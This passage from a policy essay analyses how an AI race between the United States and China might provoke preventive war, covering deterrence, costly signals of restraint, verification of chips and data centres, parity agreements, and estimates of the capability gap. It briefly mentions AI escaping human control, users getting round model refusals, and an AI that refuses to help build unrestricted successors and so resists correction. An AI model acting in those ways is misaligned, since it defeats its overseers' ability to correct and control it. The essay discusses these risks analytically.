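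Fear of retaliation might deter leaders from even a cyberattack on a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such warnings have protected the American power grid. If so, they may also deter attacks on AI projects, which would make the threat of sabotage much less credible.

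Wildeford and Delaney think the United States could rely on this fear by promising massive retaliation, but they call that strategy risky. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put more weight on resilience. They want to make the whole network of facilities and companies behind American AI better able to survive an attack, so that a rival gains less by attacking. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance, instead of threatening preventive war.

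Resilience lowers s, but it takes years to build. If China expected to be able to disrupt American AI this year but not in three years, it would have a new reason to act soon. The danger is smaller if resilience grows gradually, or if both countries build it at the same time. It is greatest if one side starts moving its most advanced computers into bunkers just as its AI begins to improve much faster.

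### What the strikes on Amazon's data centres did

The Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 give some idea of how long such damage can last. The Associated Press reported that drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates directly, and that another landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon said the strikes had damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and that water from firefighting had caused further damage. The recovery seemed to go well at first, and by the evening of 3 March Amazon was reporting progress at the Emirati sites.

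Three weeks later, more drone attacks in the area disrupted the Bahrain service, as Arab News reported in *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). Amazon later stopped billing customers in both places and said repairs would take several months, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*.

Cloud companies normally run several separate data centres in each region so that the others can take over if one fails. In *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, Christian (2026) explains that this protection broke down because the attacks damaged several sites at once. Such backup is designed for accidents and doesn't necessarily work against an enemy who can choose to attack several sites.

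*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's Bahrain cloud region was still effectively offline in mid-September, about six months after the first strikes. Amazon had given up on recovering data stored only in one of its three groups of data centres in the Emirates. It was replacing the damaged equipment but couldn't say when service would return. A lack of money hardly explained the delay, since the company had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026.

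Yet most customers were running again by then, because they had restored backups in other regions or copied data that was still accessible. The buildings were out of action for more than half a year, but much of their work had moved elsewhere. Customers permanently lost only data that had no copy elsewhere, which suggests that an AI developer with copies of its model weights in several countries could keep them through a similar attack.

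Moving a large AI project would be harder than moving a bank's website. A developer whose main training site was destroyed would need another site with enough advanced chips, and a technology executive whom Haranas interviewed said that spare capacity for AI was already scarce, so the delay might be longer than it was for most of Amazon's customers. But Amazon's sites were ordinary commercial buildings close to a war. A government that considered an AI project vital could defend it better and take computers from other users to keep it going.

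The strikes have also encouraged the United Arab Emirates to consider underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If other governments follow, a future attack of the same size may do less damage. Smaller data centres would be easier to bury than the largest ones, and could preserve enough computing power to shorten the recovery.

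### When leaders might stop holding back

Rendall and colleagues share many of these doubts about preventive war. They point out that superintelligence is still only theoretical, and that policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They also question whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. Bombing the data centres might do more, but they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless.

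Part of this argument relies on leaders not taking AI seriously, which is an uncertain basis for peace. Some American policy experts already take it seriously, as the report by the Center for a New American Security showed. Rendall and colleagues also warn that leaders who dismiss superintelligence may underestimate the risk of losing control of it.

Rendall and colleagues think, however, that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States was prepared to do in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let its rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if it became clear that the rival's best AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion.

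The limited-attack example shows how such evidence could change B's decision. B held back when it thought A had a 60% chance of rising, because the expected benefit of 0.95 was less than the cost of 1.1. If B becomes certain that A will rise, the expected benefit increases to about 1.58 and the attack is worthwhile, even though it is no more likely to succeed and no safer than before.

B's fears about defeat matter even more. The example treats nuclear war as about sixteen times worse than A's rise. If B's leaders thought domination by A would be as bad as nuclear war, L would be 50. At a 60% chance of A's rise, they would then attack unless the risk of nuclear war was above about 30%. The RAND research describes a similar danger, in which leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they thought AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and believed they could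 prevent this without starting a general war.

The case for expecting restraint is strongest while the evidence of a breakthrough is ambiguous and leaders see a rival's victory as bad but survivable. Hendrycks expects an intelligence explosion to be visible from outside, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* quotes him as saying that it would be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage." In that case, other states would have time to demand a halt before resorting to force, but uncertainty would no longer hold them back. If he is wrong, they might not notice until it was too late for an attack to help them.

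Leaders who would never bomb a data centre could still end up at war over AI through a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its own. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make such a crisis more likely to turn into war. Both sides could see themselves as fighting over Taiwan, without either having decided to attack the other's AI project.

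## The view that promises of restraint can be made believable

A rising state that fears an attack has good reason to reassure its rival before the rival's doubts about AI disappear. In theory it can't do this with a promise alone, because nothing will hold it to its word once it is dominant. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask what more the United States could do to convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if advanced AI made that easy. They call this policy "restraint." Much of their reasoning would apply equally to China if it took the lead.

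They propose restraint for America's own sake. A preventive war would probably hurt the United States badly even if it won, so giving up the ability to crush its rivals may be worthwhile if that makes such a war less likely. They see a precedent in the Cold War, when Washington at times designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

### Why a dominant state might break its word

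Trade sanctions might stop a government from breaking a treaty today, but they would hardly matter to a state whose economy had grown many times larger and whose forces no one could resist. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The shift also makes past conduct poor evidence of future restraint, since the United States may have left its rivals alone only because they could hurt it.

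The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. A new president may want different things from the last one, and the same officials may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so a rival may assume that anyone who gets it will abuse it.

The paper's appendices model these problems as a simple game. A, the rising state, first makes some sacrifice to show restraint. B, the declining state, then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would stop A's rise. If B doesn't attack, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it against B. Only an aggressive A would benefit from dominating B, but B can't tell whether A is aggressive or restrained.

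Suppose that an aggressive A would gain 100 by dominating B, that B would lose 100, and that each side would lose 20 in a war now. If A becomes dominant and leaves B alone, neither side gains or loses anything.

### Which costs make a promise believable

Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, using a classification from the political scientist Kai Quek. One is tying hands, in which a state arranges to suffer a loss only if it breaks its word. States usually do this by making the promise in public, so that breaking it would damage their reputation. If an aggressive A would gain 100 by dominating B and lose only 10 from the damage to its reputation, it would still come out 90 ahead, and its promise would not be credible. The loss has to be at least as large as the gain from domination.

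Damage to a state's reputation is unlikely to be a penalty of that size. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish a state that breaks its promises by refusing to deal with it later, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation.

Patell and Guest think domination would do some damage to the United States' reputation, because it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have grown rich and admired instead. The gain might also be small. The 100 is only what domination would add to what A could have had in peace, and advanced AI might make A enormously wealthy anyway. B would still have to guess how A's leaders valued that gain.

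Sunk costs are costs that a state pays immediately and can't recover. They can often show resolve, but they don't show restraint. Suppose B will attack unless A first burns a large sum of money. A restrained A would pay up to 20, the cost of the war it avoids. An aggressive A would pay up to 120, because it avoids the same war and also gets to dominate B afterwards. The aggressive A will therefore match any payment a restrained A would make, so B learns nothing from it. The money is also gone by the time A decides what to do with its advantage, so it has no effect on that decision.

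Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, fall due later, but the state has to pay them however it behaves. They fail to make a promise of restraint believable for the same reason, which is that an aggressive state expects to gain so much from being left alone that it will willingly pay them.

Reducible costs are more promising. The state pays in advance and can recover some of the cost later, depending on what it does. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters, which are expensive now but reduce its losses if it goes to war, so its threat to fight is more believable. To show restraint, A would instead need to recover the cost by keeping the peace. It could hand over a deposit of 120 and get it back only if it left B alone. Dominating B would then leave an aggressive A with a net loss of 20, so it would choose not to.

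The deposit can work even if B never discovers A's true intentions. An aggressive A would pay it too, and then keep its promise because breaking it had become unprofitable. The appendices do describe a case in which the deposit exposes an aggressive state, but the result is war. Suppose A is so afraid of B catching up that it counts leaving its advantage unused as a loss of 25, and B demands a deposit of 130. A would lose 30 by paying and then dominating B, 25 by paying and holding back, and 20 by fighting now, so it would refuse to pay and B would attack.

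A promise of restraint is harder to believe if A's intentions can change. In the paper's model, B keeps the peace only if the probability that a restrained A later turns aggressive is no higher than B's loss from war divided by its loss from domination, which is 20% in the example. If the chance of such a change were 5% a year, the cumulative chance would be about 19% after four years and 23% after five, so B could tolerate four years of American dominance but not five.

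Patell and Guest apply this result even to a penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive state, but it doesn't follow in that case. A new government that valued domination at 100 would not give up a deposit of 120 to get it. The danger comes from smaller penalties, or from a later government that wants domination more than anyone expected. A deposit should therefore be well above the amount that seems enough to restrain today's leaders.

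### Who would hold the deposit

An independent third party could hold the deposit in escrow. If the deposit were returned on a fixed date, an aggressive A could wait until it had the deposit back and then turn on B. The delay might still help B, which could use the time to catch up or negotiate a lasting settlement. A permanent deposit would be better, but A would agree to one only if it could keep using what it had deposited.

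Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips to make a promise of restraint believable. The United States could place many chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. This would restrain the United States only if it had too few chips at home to do without the ones abroad. The United States would also have to trust the host not to seize them for some other reason.

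Money would be a poor deposit, because a sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Patell and Guest propose increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But the threat of losing artefacts seems very unlikely to stop a government that is ready to dominate the world.

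A dominant state might also take its deposit back by force. In the example, a deposit of 120 fails to restrain A if A thinks its chance of recovering it this way is above one in six. A deposit of 500 would work unless that chance was above 80%, but no legislature is likely to approve a deposit five times as large as the prize. The holder could make theft harder by promising to destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack on B, since A would then have to strike B and the deposit's location at the same time.

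The penalty could also work without a third party. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres if the United States launches a first strike. They compare it with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. If someone can override the switch, a dominant state may find a way to do so, but if nobody can, a false alarm could be disastrous. A rival might try to cause a false alarm by faking evidence of an attack. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

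### Taking away the means of domination

A could instead take measures that make domination impossible, or at least much harder. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees. Developers might build AI systems that can't design decisive weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or systems that can do these things but always refuse. Developers don't yet know how to do either reliably. Dangerous abilities tend to appear as a system becomes more generally capable, so developers would have to suppress them deliberately. Users often find ways to make a model do what its developer has forbidden, and anyone who has the model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing.

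A more modest step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their systems should behave. The United States already promised to respect sovereignty when it signed the UN Charter. Officials could get around such a rule, but if the government had to change it in public, rivals might get some warning.

Chips could also enforce limits on the systems that run on them. Engineers have proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEGs, for this purpose. In 2025 they thought the technology might still take several years to develop, so a state that expects a breakthrough next year can't rely on it.

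Restrictions on weapons might be easier to understand. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that future weapons could have built-in limits that made them useful only for defence. He called these weapons active shields. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that would disable itself if it entered a particular country's airspace. The missile would only have to detect its location, whereas a weapon that fired only in self-defence would have to identify who had attacked first. Either side might try to give it false evidence, and when negotiating the rules, each would favour conditions it secretly knew how to fake.

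States put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised launches. These locks restrain individual officers but not the government, which keeps the codes. For active shields to reassure B, B would have to know that A couldn't remove the limits, wasn't secretly building replacements without them, and didn't have enough ordinary weapons to attack anyway. Imperfect shields might be enough if a surprise attack by A would probably fail while A could still defend itself.

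But a weapon that can only defend may still help its owner attack, as a near-perfect missile defence would. An interceptor that never leaves American airspace could therefore alarm China more than a missile that does. A's promise would have to cover the balance between its forces as well as the design of each weapon.

### What a rival could check

B would need to know that A's declared AI systems had the promised limits and that A had no undeclared systems. An inspector can test a system in a known data centre, but the test can't show what is running in a data centre the inspector has never seen. To rule out a hidden project, B might need to account for most of the advanced chips in the United States.

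Such inspections could also reveal too much. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's other weapons. Inspectors of AI might need to see its code, its training data and the plans for using it, and a rival could exploit that knowledge in war or business. The same system may serve a delivery company and an army, so inspectors can't easily check one use without seeing the other.

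Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military AI easier to recognise. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require it to run on distinct hardware or carry a verifiable mark. Early in the Cold War, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles much as they deployed space rockets. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets still stood above ground, so observers could tell them apart.

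This would do less to prove restraint, because civilian AI could help invent a decisive weapon. A breakthrough in materials or biology might give A a new way to attack B, which A could then use without further help from AI. Losing chips held abroad might then no longer matter much. Patell and Guest note that blocking every invention with a possible military use would mean giving up many of AI's benefits.

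A guarantee also has to hold for each new AI system. Developers already use AI to help build its successors, and a system that respects B's sovereignty might help to build one that doesn't. In principle, it could refuse to work on any successor without the same limits, and each generation would pass the rule on. But this method could just as easily lock in a bad rule, and it would make the system resist correction when developers need to fix goals that turn out to be wrong.

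David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, writes in his overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for checking what data centres are doing aren't ready for use. If states agreed today to pause training new models, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres restart under supervision.

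Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws lessons from the history of checking compliance with nuclear agreements. He warns against planning for every worst case and recommends starting the technical work before a political opportunity appears. B may need only enough confidence that any system A could hide would be too small to be dangerous, rather than proof that no hidden system exists.

### Steps that need no new technology

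Patell and Guest also list steps the American government could take with its existing institutions. The president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Congress could insist on hearing more about weapons developed with advanced AI, some of which the Pentagon might otherwise disclose to only a few legislators. The government could also adopt a policy against first strikes.

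Congress could demand a larger role in decisions to use force, so that a president who wanted to attack would face more opposition. The wording of such a requirement would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might be shorter and involve no troops. A president might also order the strike as a covert action, and existing exceptions to the reporting rules could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

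Private assurances are easy to give, so rivals will discount them. Regular talks can still help with the type shift problem, because each meeting gives B newer evidence about what American leaders want. The talks can also reveal whether B believes the assurances, which the United States might otherwise learn only when B attacked.

None of these steps would create a penalty anywhere near 100. Some could increase B's fear, since new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that the United States expected to have them soon.

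### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to demonstrate if a rival is sure that the United States will become dominant and that it wants to crush the rival. Demonstrating restraint is more feasible if the rival doubts that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one aggressively.

The example supports this. If war would certainly stop A, B attacks when it believes there is more than a 20% chance that A will become dominant and then use its power against B. If B is certain that A will become dominant, A must persuade B that the chance it would abuse its position is below 20%. But if B thinks A has only a 30% chance of becoming dominant, B prefers peace even if it believes there is a 66% chance that a dominant A would abuse its position. Weak measures might then be enough. If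 B started out 90% sure that A would abuse its position, they would only have to reduce that figure to 66%.

But the doubts that make restraint easier may disappear as A gets closer to a breakthrough. If B came to think A had a 90% chance of becoming dominant, A would have to bring the chance of abuse below about 22%. Measures that reassured B one year could fail the next, even if American policy didn't change. The more demanding measures take years to prepare, so A would have to start on them while they still seemed unnecessary.

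The example also shows how a signal can backfire. Suppose new limits on AI weapons lower B's estimate of the chance that A has bad intentions from 90% to 70%, but also convince B that A's chance of becoming dominant is 45% rather than 30%. The overall danger rises from 27% to about 32%, giving B more reason to attack. The safest signals are probably those that reveal little about how far A's AI has advanced, such as general limits on a president's power to start a war.

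### Combining reassurance with defence

B might doubt that an attack would work, and it might fear the consequences. Under the earlier rule for limited attacks, B attacks only if the chance of success, multiplied by p and by its loss from domination, is greater than its losses from attacking.

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller divides ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into three strategies, each of which changes part of this calculation. Denial lowers the chance of success by making the project harder to damage. Punishment raises the cost of attacking by threatening retaliation. Reassurance lowers p, while rewards make peace more valuable to B in other ways. If A reduced B's chance of success to 50% and raised B's cost from 20 to 30, B would attack only if p was above 60%. A would then need far less trust from B than if it relied on reassurance alone.

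Mueller points out that denial works poorly against low-cost attacks. A cyberattack that costs B only 1 and has a 10% chance of success would be worthwhile if p were above 10%. If B also expected to remain anonymous, the threat of punishment would do little to deter it. Even a threat to damage B's AI projects in return might fail, because a state that is losing the race could welcome equal damage to both sides.

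The strategies can also work against each other. Protecting data centres makes an attack less likely to succeed, but leaving them exposed might reassure B that it could still stop A later. Sharing technology may make B less suspicious but also better able to attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that help one strategy without harming the others, such as backup facilities and better ways of identifying who carried out a cyberattack. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, although he admits that companies seeking investors have more influence on this message than governments do.

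Mueller suggests forms of reassurance such as joint AI development and technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies. He thinks these benefits work best if they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. They give B a reason not to attack now, but they don't fully solve the commitment problem, because A could stop providing them once it no longer feared B. At present, he expects reassurance to work better with other countries than between the United States and China.

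Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he combines these promises with better intelligence, enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and a broad effort to help society withstand attacks and accidents. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". He doesn't expect promises alone to be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little.

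Mazarr's promise binds the state that might attack, whereas Patell and Guest want to bind the state that might dominate. If A came close to a decisive advantage, B would have every reason to break its promise. Mazarr thinks A is unlikely to get that close, because he expects advanced AI to arrive in many small steps and progress unevenly across fields, so that neither side faces sudden defeat. His proposal depends heavily on this assumption, since a slow and limited shift in power leaves room for a peaceful deal even without new promises. He accepts that the danger would return if one breakthrough forced either side to contemplate strategic defeat.

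Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy relies less on promises. They want the United States to be able to survive the transition whatever course the race takes, rather than organise its policy around winning or try to slow progress down. This would partly involve developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. A state that could do this would lose less if a rival moved ahead. In the example, halving B's loss from domination to 50 doubles the risk B can tolerate, from 20% to 40%, even if B trusts A no more than before.

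The declining state needs this protection most but may be least able to build it. If only the leading state prepared this way, it would become safer while its rival's fear stayed the same or grew.

### Keeping rivals level

A could also avoid becoming dominant, either by sharing its technology or by agreeing with B to advance together. Patell and Guest treat this as an alternative to restraint, because a state that never gains overwhelming power doesn't have to promise to use it well. A wouldn't have to make B its equal. In the earlier example of a sudden shift, leaving B a 24% chance of winning a later war was enough to keep the peace.

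How much B would have to trust A depends heavily on what A shares. A could stop sending money or cut off access to its models as soon as it felt secure. If A gave B a copy of a model's weights, it couldn't take that copy back, so B wouldn't have to trust A to keep providing it. But B might still depend on A for the next model, and each additional copy would increase the risk of theft or misuse.

The most detailed plan for advancing together is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country also remains able to destroy the other's computing power.

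Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains the checks in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Both governments would supervise the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that the other side could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. The team estimates that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Alexander thinks China would have a reason to accept, since it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. Washington would be harder to persuade for the same reason.

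A deal of this kind is also a promise that either side could break. Its advantage over a promise of restraint is that the other side would have a chance to notice a breach while the two were still close in power. This advantage depends on how accurate the estimates for hidden chips are, which come from the plan's own designers, and on how long the deal has to last. Alexander expects better chips and algorithms to make small secret projects more dangerous over time, and he notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

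Equal access to AI wouldn't guarantee equal power either. Alexander points out that if AI made the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would become about nine times larger relative to China's in ten years. The plan therefore confines the fastest growth to special zones that all the parties can monitor, so keeping rivals equally powerful would mean regulating much more than AI.

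*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stopping the most dangerous work altogether. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI models, track chips, and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. Inspectors might find it easier to enforce a halt than to judge whether two countries were advancing at the same speed. But the ban on research would be harder to check than the limits on computing, because a few people can do research without a large data centre.

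Some American organisations reject parity with China as an aim. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China because AI could soon alter the balance of power. That prospect might also frighten Beijing into attacking, so a policy of staying ahead needs believable restraint more than a policy of parity does. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a security think tank, doubts that China would keep an agreement. It says Beijing has a long record of taking the benefits of trade deals while using its power to prevent others from enforcing them. An AI agreement would therefore need checks that worked without Beijing's goodwill.

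The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a planned dialogue on AI safety that came out of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement. The think tank IFP wants the United States to use the talks to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement on managing rapid AI progress. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy that also calls for investing in verification technology, so that Washington would have the option of an agreement if it later wanted one.

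## How large and how sudden the shift could be

A rising state most needs to make believable promises when power is about to shift far and fast. In the running example, the chance that B, the declining state, would win a war has to drop from 50% to below about 23% in a single period before war becomes unavoidable. A larger fall can make war unavoidable even if it takes somewhat longer. If a period is a year and B's chance falls from 50% to 5% in equal steps over three years, the most B can get from peace is the whole prize for three years, worth 2.71, and then a share worth 1.09, both in today's terms. The total, 3.80, is less than the 4 B expects from fighting at once. If the fall takes four years, peace can give B up to 4.42, so a deal is possible.

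For AI, then, the question is whether it could turn an even contest into a hopeless one within about three years. A country with better AI models still has to put them to use in its economy and armed forces, and that use has to change who would win a war. Writers on the race often skip these steps and go straight from better models to victory. Almost all the measurements are of the models, although only the odds of winning enter the calculation.

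### The gap between American and Chinese models

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It found that every model at the frontier on this scale since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 and the best Chinese models about 145.

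Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI. Chinese developers release much of their work as open-weight models, so this partly measures the same gap as the comparison between the two countries. The gap in points is about the same as the one between the countries at the end of 2025, although four months is less than China's earlier average delay. That can happen when the frontier moves faster, because models then gain more points each month. The gap in points is a better guide to how much the leader's AI can do that its rival's can't, and the gap in months is a better guide to how long that advantage will last.

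Other measures suggest a closer race. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index concluded in April that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead. According to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, that figure comes from Arena, which ranks models by people's votes for the better of two answers. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

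These percentages are hard to interpret because a model that scores 3% lower may answer everyday questions almost as well and still fail at the hardest research tasks. The rankings also leave out models that companies have built but not released. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points to a further gap between OpenAI's best released model and an internal one, so the American lead may be larger than it appears from released models.

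Still, none of these measures shows a lead of several years. If the pattern since 2023 continues, the United States would have any given level of AI to itself for four to fourteen months.

### How fast the frontier is moving

The same delay creates a larger capability gap when progress is faster. A seven-month lead amounts to about 9 points if the best models gain 15 points a year, and about 17 points if they gain 29. Those are roughly the rates before and after October 2025 that the evaluation group METR estimated for Anthropic, using an internal index that also combines many tests. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, includes both rates.

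*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's researchers looked at data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and they were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. They guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year.

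The estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

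A second sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI's pretraining losses. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the losses OpenAI published for 13 models, tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means that the probability a model typically gave to the correct next piece of text used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%.

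Loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Mowshowitz notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published a similar curve for his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out the same limitation.

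There are also less dramatic explanations for both findings. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that its sudden improvement in 2026 may show it catching up all at once. In a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another user, nostalgebraist (2024), points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's speed-up a year later may be the same change arriving late. Three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but the fourth showed no acceleration.

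The disagreement matters for the theory because a single jump in speed would enlarge a lead once, whereas a compounding speed-up would keep enlarging it. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A superhuman AI researcher here means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

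Their biggest piece of evidence was METR's study, which they took to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The same group has also overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, a figure the group later revised to about 75%.

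Benchmark results may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examined the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, comparing extrapolations from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A model that could do a week's work according to a benchmark might manage only an hour or two of a real project.

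### What would widen or close the gap

At 1.7 times the old pace, a seven-month American lead would equal about twelve months of progress at the old pace. The lead would stop growing once Chinese developers had copied the systems behind the speed-up, unless newer systems had sped up American research again by then.

Copying a rival's model could be less useful to a government with less computing power. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although ciw.news adds that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, estimates that the United States has more than five million chips devoted to AI. A government with the same model as its rival but a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many copies for research or military planning. Delaney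 suggests that having less computing power might keep China behind even if it had America's best models.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes research finding that China is also more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. But the same newsletter reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. This would narrow the gap in computing power only slightly.

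Theft could close much of the remaining gap. Lifland and colleagues expect that if American companies build a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method for training it, and perhaps the finished model. Published research also helps followers. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report partly to avoid helping other developers, which suggests that even a general account of its methods would help them. If American companies become more secretive as AI research speeds up, Chinese developers will learn less from published American research and have more reason to steal.

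American developers might also slow down on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only once they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures for this purpose. If Chinese developers did not join in, such limits would shrink the American lead and make preventive war less attractive to China without anyone having to promise restraint.

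### From better models to stronger states

CNAS describes five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China, and some might do so faster than others. AGI could speed up economic growth and increase what a country can produce, which would change its odds of winning a war gradually, over several years, as it bought more weapons. AGI could also give a country new military capabilities, which might change those odds much sooner.

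AGI could also let one country dominate the world's information. B might then lose its allies or its people's support, without any direct change in the military balance. AGI could escape human control on a large scale, and the country that built it might suffer along with everyone else. It might also have political effects, such as a loss of social cohesion, that weaken the leading state. A Chinese government that foresaw only these last two effects might want to stop American AI, but not because it expected the United States to become stronger.

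Jacob Stokes, the report's author, warns that none of this is automatic, because a state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. He divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it alone, and both have it. These phases might blur together.

If the measured gap of about seven months holds, the United States would have AGI alone for roughly that long before Chinese developers caught up. It could use that time to seek a military advantage that China couldn't match, but building new weapons usually takes much longer, so both countries might have AGI for years before it changed their forces very much. A longer lead or much faster weapons production would make the period when only one state has AGI far more dangerous.

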